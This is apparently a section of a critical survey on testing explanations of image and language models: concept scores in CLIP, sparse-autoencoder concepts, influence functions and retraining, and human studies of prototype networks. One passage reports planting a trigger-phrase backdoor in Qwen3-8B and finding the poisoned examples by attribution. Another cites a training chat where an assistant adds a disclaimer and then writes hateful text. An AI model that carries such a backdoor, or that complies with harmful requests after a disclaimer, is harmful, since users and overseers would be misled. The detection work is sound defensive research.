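Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, removed the class name without narrowing the choice first. GPT-3's descriptions classified 59.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly with the names and 15.5% without them. The names alone scored 55.3%. Random guessing would score 0.1%, so the descriptions contain some information, but far less than the printed explanation suggests. Some of the drop may come from lost context, since without the name, "long tail" no longer refers to a mouse.

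Gare and colleagues blame GPT-3's lack of access to the pictures. It describes strawberries as red, for example, but one test set consists entirely of colorless drawings. They therefore used training images to pick five descriptions per class from the same pool, which raised accuracy without names to 19.4%. A larger pool of visual attributes raised it to 23.8%.

They conclude that the selection makes the difference, not the vocabulary, but their other results suggest the opposite. Without the limit of five, and with 16 images per class to guide the weighting, GPT-3's pool reached 18.1% and the larger pool reached 45.5%. Changing the vocabulary under identical selection therefore added 27 points, far more than selection added to GPT-3's pool.

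In an experiment in their supplement, they represented each photograph by its similarities to 1,024 texts and trained a linear classifier on those numbers. The classifier was 71.1% accurate on ImageNet when the texts were real attributes and 65.4% when they were random strings. A classifier trained on CLIP's own image vectors was 73.1% accurate. Similarities to a thousand arbitrary vectors preserve much of the image vector, so a classifier can perform well even when its "concepts" are gibberish, and its accuracy doesn't prove that they are meaningful. The accuracy gap between real and random text was 9 points on a collection of artworks and cartoons, but less than 3 on a collection of natural photographs that tend to mislead classifiers.

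All these figures come from a new preprint, and the main experiments use a single, fairly old version of CLIP. The preprint proposes that anyone who claims interpretability for such descriptions should also report accuracy without class names. This would take little effort and would expose much of the problem.

Descriptions can also be evaluated without measuring accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the names and represented each image by its similarities to the remaining descriptions. They checked whether neighboring images in this representation were also neighbors in DINOv2, a vision network that uses no text. If four of an image's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both, its score is 0.4. On two bird datasets and one of everyday objects, random descriptions scored much lower than meaningful ones, even where classification accuracy with names was comparable.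 This shows that the meaningful descriptions as a set have content CLIP can use, but it doesn't validate the interpretation of any single description.

### Whether a score tracks its words

The reading "it saw the beak" requires the score for "beak" to be higher when a beak is visible. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests this by comparing images of the same class with and without a given feature. CLIP gave the higher score to the image without the feature 40–50% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The score seems to depend heavily on whether the class usually has the feature, so a hen facing away from the camera could still score high for "beak".

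Concept bottleneck models score an image on a list of named concepts and predict from those scores alone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses terms from Roman law as an irrelevant list for such models, along with random strings. One of the four image-text models it examines gave high scores to both relevant and irrelevant concepts.

### Removing concepts from an image's vector

Some references have no words to scramble. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, explain why a network rates two images as similar by editing the images' vectors. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions v₁, v₂, … and rebuilds each image's vector a from a few of them:

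a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

Each direction vₖ counts as a concept, and uₖ is the amount of that concept in the image. Removing concept k means subtracting uₖvₖ. The concept's importance is how much the similarity falls when it is removed from the first image, plus how much it falls when it is removed from the second. People name the concepts by looking at the image patches that activate them most. For two striped garments, the most important concept seemed to be stripes. Another concept seemed to be the contrast between a garment and its background, which a fashion retailer would probably not want to count.

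Roberts and colleagues checked whether their edited vectors stay realistic by measuring how far the whole collection of vectors shifted (the Wasserstein distance) and how far each edited vector lay from its nearest unedited neighbors. They used collages of four small pictures and, for comparison, edited the pixels by blanking, blurring or otherwise replacing one picture. On the neighbor measure, where lower is better, removing a concept scored 0.65 to 1.08 across six encoders, and the pixel edits scored 1.06 to 2.55. But a smaller edit stays closer to the original whatever its direction, and an edit of size zero would count as perfectly realistic on these measures.

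Next, they tested whether the importances contain enough information to recover the similarity score. They computed 1,500 importances for each of 3,000 pairs of images and fitted a linear regression to 80% of the pairs. On the remaining 20%, R² (the share of variation the regression accounts for) was 0.94 for cosine similarity and 0.87 for Euclidean distance. With importances from blurring the images, R² was 0.73 and 0.82.

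Much of this success follows from algebra. Roberts and colleagues prove that if the dictionary rebuilds the vectors exactly and the similarity is a dot product, the importances add up to exactly twice the similarity. This holds whether or not the dictionary's directions mean anything. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 4) have a dot product of 10. If the "concepts" are the two coordinates, their importances are 12 and 8. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the importances to 24 and −4. Both pairs add up to 20, so both sets of directions recover the score, but the explanations of what produced it differ.

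The regression can also fail for reasons unrelated to the concepts themselves. With 2,000 concepts, R² for cosine similarity fell to −14.8, far worse than always guessing the average. The regression had to fit 2,000 weights from 2,400 pairs, so overfitting is a likely cause.

Another of their checks swaps the concepts that differ between two collages and confirms that the similarity stays about the same. An edit that did nothing would also pass this check. Removing concepts that the two collages shared is a more informative test, and it lowered their cosine similarity in 91% to 95% of pairs. The missing control is an edit of equal size along random directions, which would show how much of the drop is due to the concepts.

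### Choosing what to scramble

Scrambling the content of a diagnostic reading while keeping everything else the same should make the reading fail. What should stay the same depends on the claim. Replacing "red crown" with random words tests whether the phrase adds more than another variation on the name would. Replacing it with "blue crown", which is still a plausible description of a bird, is a better test of whether the color matters. If it does, the score should fall for photographs with a visible red crown but not for those where the crown is hidden. Experimenters can apply the same principle to explanations that cite training examples by randomizing the trained network.

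Menon and Vondrick's work on bias shows why such a control matters even when the edit makes obvious sense. Their classifier was biased toward Western weddings, partly because GPT-3's description put the groom in a tuxedo. They added sets of descriptions with other clothing, such as a dashiki or a kimono, and counted a photograph as a wedding if any set outscored the other classes. Accuracy improved considerably on wedding photographs from several cultures. But every photograph in that collection showed a wedding, so an extra set could only raise accuracy or leave it unchanged, whatever words it contained. Adding the same number of sets with random garments would show how much of the improvement came from the dashiki and the kimono. Testing photographs of other events would show how many of them the classifier now mistakes for weddings.

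## Removing training examples and training again

Explanations that cite training examples often take the form "this is a cat because these similar photographs were cats." This may mean that the trained network represents the new photograph much as it represents those training photographs, which anyone with the network can check by comparing vectors. Or it may mean that the network would have answered differently if those photographs had been missing from the training set. Testing this second claim, which is about influence, directly requires training another network without them.

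Similarity and influence can come apart in either direction. A photograph with many near-duplicates in the training set can be very similar to the input but have almost no influence. A mislabeled photograph that looks nothing like the input could still shift the boundary between two classes enough to change the answer. (The path kernel's terms measure neither, since they record each example's share of the change during one training run.)

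### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

The direct test is leave-one-out retraining. An experimenter trains one model on the full dataset D and another on D without the example z, then compares some measurement m of the two models, such as the loss on one test photograph. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the influence of z as

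influence(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

where θ(D) stands for the weights that training produces from D. For a dataset of a million examples, computing this for every example would take a million extra training runs, so researchers usually estimate it.

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which comes from classical statistics. Instead of deleting the example, one imagines slightly reducing its weight in the training loss and works out how fast the model's weights would move in response. Extending that rate to a full deletion gives the estimate. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, give the usual formula for the influence of a training example on a test example:

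I = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

Here g_test and g_train are the gradients of the loss on the two examples, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives more weight to directions where the loss is flatter, because a small change to the loss moves the optimum further in those directions. If the result is positive, removing the training example is predicted to raise the loss on the test example. Without H⁻¹, the formula is a dot product of gradients, so an influence function is a kind of similarity corrected for curvature.

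If a model's only parameter is a number w, which it predicts for every input, then fitting it to the values 2, 4 and 9 with half the squared error as the loss makes w their average, 5. Deleting the 9 lowers w to 3, a fall of 2. The estimate divides the gradient of the loss on the 9, which is 5 − 9 = −4, by the Hessian, which is 1, and multiplies the result by the example's weight in the training loss, 1/3. This predicts a fall of 4/3, or about 1.33. The estimate is too small because deleting an example also makes the loss less curved, which the formula ignores. With 1,000 examples, it would be only 0.1% too small.

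The standard derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training finds it, which is unrealistic for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a justification that doesn't require a single lowest point. They prove that, under certain assumptions and with long enough training, influence functions approximate the estimates one would get by differentiating through every step of the training run.

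### Minimum requirements for a similarity measure

Similarity is much cheaper to compute than influence, so it matters which measures of similarity reflect the model at all. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, compared 14 measures that pick the most relevant training example for an input. Nine of them compare raw inputs or hidden-layer vectors, and the other five compare gradients. The researchers gave each measure three tests:

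- **Model randomization.** Rank the training examples by their relevance to an input, then replace the trained network with a randomly initialized one and rank them again. If the two rankings are much alike, the measure probably ignores what the network learned.
- **Identical class.** The most relevant training example should belong to the class that the model predicted. Otherwise, the explanation would be "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog."
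- **Identical subclass.** The experimenters merge the original classes at random into two new ones, A and B, and train a network to tell A from B. If A contains cats and frogs, the most relevant example for a cat should still be a cat.

The table gives the results for eight of the measures. The scores for the two class tests are averages, and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
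|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine in the last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product in the last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine over all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | **0.996** | **0.753** |
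| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients. The result for last-layer distances is slightly encouraging for prototype networks, which compute something similar, but the study excluded models with built-in explanations.

Hanawa and colleagues call these tests minimal requirements, so failing one is a reason to reject a measure, though passing all three is only weak evidence for it. A measure that ranked training examples by one arbitrary neuron's activity would probably pass the randomization test, because a random network would order them differently. A measure that returned a randomly chosen training cat whenever the model predicted "cat" would score perfectly on the identical class test. None of the tests involves removing a training example. The two class tests assess plausibility, which Hanawa and colleagues define as whether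 an explanation would convince a user.

The influence function is the measure in the table designed to estimate the effect of removal, yet its top example usually came from the wrong class. Its low scores show that an influential example can be an implausible explanation. The length of the gradients is a likely reason for these scores. A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, and examples that a network fits badly tend to have long gradients, so a few odd examples can top the list for many inputs. Dividing by the lengths, which gives the cosine, raised the identical class score from 0.372 to 0.779 for influence functions and from 0.701 to 0.996 for plain gradients. This makes the explanations more plausible but discards information about how strongly an example affects the weights.

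The identical subclass test can even penalize an accurate measure. A network trained only to tell A from B doesn't have to distinguish cats from frogs if both belong to the same class. If it represents them alike, a measure that returns a frog as the most similar example to a cat has described the network correctly. Hanawa and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that an explanation should be plausible to any user, including one who doesn't see why a frog is relevant.

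### Texts that state a fact and texts that change the answer

With language models, the two meanings of "because of this training example" lead to different searches. Someone who wants to know where a model learned a fact could look for training passages that state it, or for passages that make the model more likely to produce it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary text search was better at retrieving passages that state a fact, while gradient-based methods were better at finding passages that affect the prediction. A passage can state a fact without affecting the prediction much, because if thousands of passages state the same fact, any one of them may have taught the model very little.

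Li, Le and colleagues found a similar split in OLMo-3-7B, an openly published language model fine-tuned on 2.2 million conversations. They compared three ways of finding the training examples behind an answer. RepSim ranks examples by the cosine between last-layer vectors. LoGRA and their own method, LoRIF, are influence functions that work on compressed gradients. For 1,000 queries, another language model rated the relevance of each method's top example from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical).

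They also ran a version of the tail-patch test from Chang and colleagues. They trained the finished model for one more step on the eight highest-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the original answer rose.

| Method | Relevance of the top example (1–5) | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim (similar vectors) | 2.83 | 0.144 |
| LoGRA (influence function) | 2.49 | 0.546 |
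| LoRIF (influence function) | 3.04 | 0.986 |

RepSim's examples were more relevant than LoGRA's, but removing them had about a quarter of the effect. LoRIF did best on both measures, so an example can be both relevant and influential.

The tail-patch test favors gradient-based methods, because a dot product of gradients estimates the effect of one small training step, which is nearly what the test measures. Its results are good evidence that vector similarity doesn't identify the examples with the strongest immediate effect, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if those examples had been missing from the start, because the test adds training at the end and removes nothing.

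One case from the same experiments shows what similarity can miss. In one training conversation, a user asks for a hateful monologue, presented as neutral documentation of an alternate future, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies. LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked this conversation first for many queries that didn't resemble it, including one about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and one about negligence and consumer protection. RepSim retrieved conversations on the same topics as the queries, which had much less effect in the tail-patch. Li, Le and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying.

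That is possible, but they never retrained OLMo, and the conversation may have ranked high only because its gradient is unusually large. Such an example can top the list for many unrelated queries, as may have happened in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. Retraining without this conversation and others like it would test whether the proposed habit came from them. If it did, the retrained model should comply less often with requests of this type.

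### Retraining as a noisy yardstick

Researchers judge estimates of influence against the results of retraining, but retraining doesn't give the same result every time. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random batches, so two runs on the same dataset produce different models. When a model trained without an example makes a different prediction, the cause may be the missing example or the randomness of training.

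Random variation between training runs can easily be larger than the effect of removing one example. Suppose the loss on a test sentence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one training example raises the loss by 0.001 on average. If we compare one run with the example and one without, the typical chance difference is about 0.07, or 70 times the effect. Reducing the standard error of the average difference to half the effect would take 20,000 independent runs with the example and 20,000 without.

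Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating this randomness as a nuisance. They regard training as drawing a model from a probability distribution that depends on the dataset. An example's influence is then the difference between the distributions of outputs with and without it. Researchers can measure this difference by comparing the averages, the variances, or the whole distributions, for instance with the Wasserstein distance.

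The choice can change which example counts as most influential. In a small regression problem with one input variable, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. A method that measures only averages would miss the second point's role in keeping the trained models in agreement. On handwritten digits, the researchers predicted which training images would change the variance of an output while barely changing its average, and retraining confirmed their predictions.

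This matters for explanations of single predictions, because often the most anyone can say is that removing a photograph from the training data would have made a given answer somewhat less probable. Saying "the model would have answered differently without this photograph" wrongly suggests that training could have produced only one model.

### A check with 2,550 training runs

Li, Le and colleagues took this randomness into account when they compared influence scores with actual retraining. They used GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, and a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. Before computing any scores, they picked 50 of the sequences at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they then trained one model on all the data and 50 more, each with a different one of those sequences left out, for a total of 2,550 runs.

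Within each seed, all 51 runs started from the same weights and processed the data in the same order. Removing a sequence left its batch with seven instead of eight. Pairing the runs this way removes much of the chance variation, and averaging over the seeds removes more.

For each of 487 test texts, the researchers then ranked the 50 removals by how much they raised the loss and compared that ranking with the one predicted by the influence scores. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. If the scores and the measured effects were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.4 would mean that the scores put a little under two thirds of pairs in the right order, compared with half by chance. Influence functions therefore predict the effect of removing single examples, but not accurately enough to reliably rank two examples with similar scores. Some of the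 disagreement probably comes from noise left in the measured effects, even with 50 seeds.

Another experiment did include similarity between vectors, which this one left out. It used the full training set of 232,585 sequences and 100 random halves of it, with five models trained on each half. The researchers predicted how well the models from one half would do on a test text by adding up the scores of all the sequences in that half. The table gives the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results.

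| Method | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| RepSim (similar vectors) | 0.010 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.058 |
| LoGRA | 0.312 |
| LoRIF | 0.343 |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 |

EK-FAC is an influence-function method that recomputes the gradients for every batch of queries. It took 20 hours where LoRIF took under five minutes.

Vector similarity barely predicted the effect of retraining. A text's nearest neighbors may still influence it. Each prediction is the sum of more than 100,000 scores, so small differences among thousands of unrelated texts could outweigh a few close matches. RepSim also used only the vector for the last word fragment of each text, and a different vector might work better.

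A final experiment removed whole groups. For each of ten test texts, the researchers deleted the sequences with the highest or the lowest influence scores and trained again with three seeds. They measured perplexity, a form of prediction error on which lower is better. The results for LoRIF were as follows:

| Sequences removed | Change after removing the highest-scoring | Change after removing the lowest-scoring |
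|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Removing data also shortens the training, but this affects both columns, and the number removed is the same within each row, so the gap between the columns must come from which sequences were missing. Deleting a quarter of the data made the predictions much worse or somewhat better, depending on the scores of the deleted sequences. This is stronger evidence than the correlations for single removals, although it comes from only ten texts and from the developers of the method. LoGRA's results were close to LoRIF's.

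### Which change a score predicts

Two influence scores may disagree because one is inaccurate, or because they predict the results of different experiments. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that researchers too often assume one score is inaccurate. The paper defines an influence score by three choices: which behavior of the model to measure, what to do to the training example, and how to obtain the changed model.

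| Score | Behavior measured | What happens to the example | How the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of vectors | Output of a linear final layer | It gets an extra loss that ignores its label | One training step on the final layer |
| Similarity of gradients | Loss on the query | It gets more weight | One training step |
| Influence function | Loss on the query | It gets slightly more weight | The weights settle at a nearby optimum |
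| Leave-one-out | Any behavior | It disappears | Full retraining |

The entry for vector similarity gives an exact account of what a similarity score can claim. Let φ be the encoder, and let the final layer compute f(x) = w · φ(x). Keep the encoder fixed and take one training step of size η that raises the output for a training example x′, whatever its label. The step changes w to w + ηφ(x′), so the output for a query q rises by

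η φ(q) · φ(x′)

This is the similarity of the two vectors times a constant. Dot-product similarity is therefore an exact measure of influence, but for an experiment that few people would choose to run. The experiment leaves out retraining, the encoder's own learning, and the label.

The omissions matter even for a single training step. They decompose the effect of a step on one training example into a product of three factors: how the measured behavior depends on the query's output, how strongly the two examples interact in the network, and how much the network still has to learn from the training example. Vector similarity includes only a version of the second factor. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 for one training photograph and 0.6 for another. With the usual two-class loss, the learning signals at the output are 0.001 and 0.4. If the photographs are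 equally similar to the query, a step on the second moves the query's output 400 times as far.

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested the framework with a simple classifier of clothing images that has a single best set of weights, so they could compute the effects of their interventions accurately. The ranking of the training data depended on whether they removed an example or gave it more weight, and on whether they measured the query's loss or its score for one class. The ranking from a single training step was nearly unrelated to the one from an influence function. Disagreement between two scores therefore does not show that either is wrong.

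To test the scores on practical tasks, the researchers planted faults in the training data and checked which scores found them. In one test, 20% of the training labels for an image classifier were wrong. They measured detection with the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.2, the share of faulty labels. Vector similarity scored 0.216, barely above the random ranking's 0.198. It had little chance of finding these faults because it ignores labels. TracIn, which adds up gradient products over several stages of training, scored 0.349 using the loss on trusted images and 0.602 using the output for the correct class.

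A fairer test of similarity used the language model Qwen3-8B. The experimenters trained a backdoor into the model, so that it gave a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts. They also included harmless training examples that used the same phrase in other contexts and had correct answers.

| Method | Detection of the harmful examples | Harmless trigger examples wrongly flagged |
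|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.105 | 10.2% |
| Vector similarity | 0.492 | 21.2% |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 2.9% |
| TracIn, output for the answer | 0.872 | 0.1% |

Similarity easily beat the random ranking and three other gradient methods, none of which scored above 0.221, though its results varied widely between training runs. But it flagged harmless examples that contained the trigger about twice as often as chance, presumably because they resembled the query. TracIn mostly avoided them. When the researchers removed the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest by the output for the answer and trained again, the backdoor's success rate fell from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. So those examples, as a group, had taught the model the backdoor.

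### Retrieval as a proxy for influence

Some developers offer similar training examples as part of an explanation but openly decline to call them causes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs built to be interpretable. The model's output scores are exact sums of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. For any passage it writes, the system can also display similar passages from the training data.

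The introduction says that Steerling-8B traces its predictions "to training data", which readers could easily take as a claim about influence. The detailed account, however, says that these results, unlike the concept contributions, don't come from the model's own computation, and calls the method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account."

Madsen and colleagues use a proxy because influence functions would require too many computing resources with about 11 billion training passages. Storage figures support this. LoRIF's most compact index for OLMo-3-7B, a model of similar size, took 81 gigabytes for 2.2 million examples. At the same size per example, 11 billion passages would need more than 400 terabytes, while Steerling's index of vectors takes about 0.8 terabytes.

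The model's developers also argue that the retrieval suits this model in particular. Training aligned its internal vectors with concepts that people recognize, so passages with similar vectors should tend to share concepts with the output. A user can open the sources of the retrieved passages and check what they say. These benefits are reasonable, though the developers are describing their own model.

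The way the search works weakens the argument from the model's vectors. The index contains vectors from a separate, much smaller embedding model, not from Steerling. The developers had already run this embedding model over the whole training set to label it with concepts. For each search, a small network translates Steerling's vector for a passage into the embedding model's space. The developers trained this translator to reproduce the vector that the embedding model would give the same passage. With a perfect translator, the search would therefore return exactly the passages that the embedding model finds from the text alone, and nothing specific to Steerling would affect the result. Even a randomly initialized network in Steerling's place might produce much the same list, if its vectors preserved enough of the text and a new translator were trained for it.

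Madsen and colleagues tested the search by looking up 1,000 passages already in the index, and 96.8% of the time the passage itself was among the top ten results. This shows that the compressed index loses little accuracy compared with an exact search. Testing whether the retrieved passages influenced an answer would take a different experiment. One could train smaller versions of Steerling without those passages, then compare the change in their answers with the change after removing the same number of random passages on the same topic.

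## Whether people can use the explanations

Removing training examples or painting over a bird's head in an image tests whether an explanation accurately describes the model. These experiments don't involve the people who read the explanation, and they may misread an accurate explanation or have no use for it.

Studies with human participants measure different abilities. Some test whether people find a prototype similar to the patch it matched. Others test simulatability, how well people can work out the model's answer from its explanation, or ask people to tell the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Someone could agree that two woodpecker heads look alike and correctly guess that the network answered "red-bellied woodpecker", but still not notice that the bird belongs to another species.

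*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that raise a class's score in an ordinary network. Participants saw heat maps for four candidate species on photographs that the network had misclassified. They identified the network's answer 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Whether the matched patches look alike

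Davoodi and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the first two tasks, workers had to answer seven practice questions correctly to qualify, and two of every ten questions after that checked their attention. They needed to know what a bird is but not how to tell species apart. The study covered six prototype networks trained on birds, cars and seven groups of animals, as well as ACE, a method that groups similar image patches without classifying anything.

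In the first task, participants judged whether a prototype showed a relevant, identifying part of its subject. In the second, they judged whether the prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph showed the same thing. In both tasks, they saw two candidates side by side and could accept either, both or neither. In the third task, used for five of the networks, they guessed the model's answer.

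| Method | Prototype accepted | Match judged similar | Model's answer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

A clear prototype did not ensure a convincing match. Participants accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches, even though the researchers chose the prototypes that mattered most to each classification. The percentages depend on how the matches are displayed, since a fair match may look worse beside a good one. A useful control would have paired prototypes with random patches of other birds to measure how often people accept meaningless matches.

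Kim and colleagues compared people's ratings with the networks' own scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, almost no relationship. For ProtoPNet, they report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in two experiments, neither significant, and conclude that the network's judgments differ from people's. These results are weak evidence for that conclusion. Kim and colleagues treat a negative correlation as the sign of agreement, presumably because the best match has rank 1, so both results lean toward agreement. The p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are what ten data points would give, too few to detect a moderate relationship reliably. Davoodi and colleagues' result is better evidence against ProtoPNet's matches.

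Experts may see similarities that other people miss. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports the opinion of only one radiologist, who compared each of 30 image patches with the ProtoPNet prototype it had activated most and judged 20 of the pairs clinically similar. She found the explanations satisfying enough for only half of the masses that the network classified as benign.

### Guessing the model's answer

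For the third task, Davoodi and colleagues showed participants 607 explanation sets. Each set contained the ten prototypes that best matched a photograph, in order, with the matching regions. Each prototype had a confidence value, scaled so that the best match had 100%, and a number that stood for its species or car model. Participants had to guess which number the network had chosen, and earned a reward only if they did well enough to rule out random guessing.

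For every network except ProtoPool, participants guessed the network's choice correctly at least 85% of the time. They could have done this without looking at the pictures. If seven of the ten rows are labelled "species 14" and three are labelled "species 80", the answer is probably 14. The instructions also told participants that the network's choice depended on how similar and how frequent the prototypes were.

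The researchers also used only photographs for which the network gave the same answer from its ten best matches as from all its prototypes. This made guessing easier, but ProtoPool still did badly. Its prototypes each belong to several species, so the researchers listed the top three species for each one. A set could therefore contain 30 numbers, many repeated across rival species, so counting them helped much less.

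In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues hid ProtoPNet's scores and showed participants the matched patches for four candidate species. On photographs that the network had classified correctly, participants picked the right species, which was also the network's answer, 54.5% of the time. Davoodi and colleagues used different photographs and participants, so the gap between 54.5% and their 96.0% is only suggestive. A direct test would repeat their task with the pictures blanked out. If people still guessed correctly about 96% of the time, the pictures would have contributed nothing to ProtoPNet's simulatability.

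### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* consisted of 19 experiments with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. In some, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the others, they tried to choose the correct prediction from four. Kim and colleagues used bird photographs and left out the species' names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

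| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs the model classified correctly. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small windows of the image.

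Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions, but their experiments don't show that explanations raised trust, because no group judged the predictions without them. The researchers omitted such a group because, with the species' names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging. Instead, they compared the results with 50%, the rate expected by chance. ProtoPNet's result of 53.6% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it is indistinguishable from chance.

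ProtoPNet's explanations helped people somewhat. Participants believed its correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, the largest gap of the four methods. ProtoTree's gap was only 3 points. But someone who relied on ProtoPNet's explanations would still have accepted more than half of its mistakes.

These results come from simplified explanations. A full ProtoTree explanation has up to ten decisions from a tree of 511 nodes. This overwhelmed participants in pilot tests, so in the main study they made only the last two decisions. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues showed the pairs of matching patches without the scores and weights. Participants therefore never saw the exact sum, which is the main reason for calling the model interpretable.

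Participants still wanted explanations, and said they would prefer a model without them only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones, such as driving. Their ratings of their own understanding fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5, after they learned how they had done on the tasks.

### Isolated parts in a pilot study

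If leakage is part of the problem, people should do better with IsoPartFormer, the model that encodes each part of a bird separately. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this on 33 people with tasks based on *HIVE*. In the table, the removal correlation is the rank correlation between the contribution an explanation assigns to each part and the measured effect of removing that part.

| Method | Removal correlation | Model's answer predicted | Correct species picked from four |
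|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 0.94 | 51.5% | 43.4% |
| ProtoViT | 0.11 | 46.5% | 39.4% |
| Grad-CAM | not measured | 38.4% | 40.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 0.34 | 33.3% | 25.3% |

IsoPartFormer came first on both tasks, and its users' confidence best distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 2.95 when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong, while average ratings for the other methods ranged from 2.3 to 2.7. Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that faithful explanations make a model's decisions easier to anticipate.

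The evidence for this is weak. The only difference reported as significant is between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02). All the percentages are multiples of 1/99, which is consistent with three trials per person for each method. People would then have predicted the model's answer correctly 51 times out of 99 with IsoPartFormer and 46 times with ProtoViT, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

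The order of the other two classifiers also doesn't fit the suggestion. PDiscoFormer's explanations predicted the effects of removal better than ProtoViT's did, but people predicted PDiscoFormer's answers less well. Although IsoPartFormer's explanations ranked the effects of removal almost perfectly, people could predict its answer only about half the time.

Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. On photographs the network had classified correctly, participants using Grad-CAM picked the right species 71.2% of the time in *HIVE* but 49.0% in the pilot.

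### Sonographers estimating the age of a fetus

Most of these participants had no special knowledge of the subject. Doctors might find prototypes more useful. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) repeats a common claim that prototypes appeal to clinicians because clinicians often recall typical cases when making judgments.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician. The participants estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of their heads, 65 images at each of three stages. At the first stage they worked alone, at the second they also had a network's estimate, and at the third they had its explanation too. The stages were at least 24 hours apart.

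The network was a version of ProtoPNet that estimated age in ranges of about two weeks. Nicolson and colleagues removed small weights so that four prototypes accounted for an average of 80% of the model's reasoning, up from 42%. Each explanation showed regions of training images beside similar regions of the new scan, along with heat maps.

| | Alone | With estimates | With estimates and explanations |
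|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the network's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The network's estimates helped participants a great deal, but the further improvement with explanations was not significant. With explanations, six participants improved by 0.2 to 7.1 days and four got worse by 0.4 to 4.6 days. The stages always came in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The network alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so the participants would have done better by copying its estimates.

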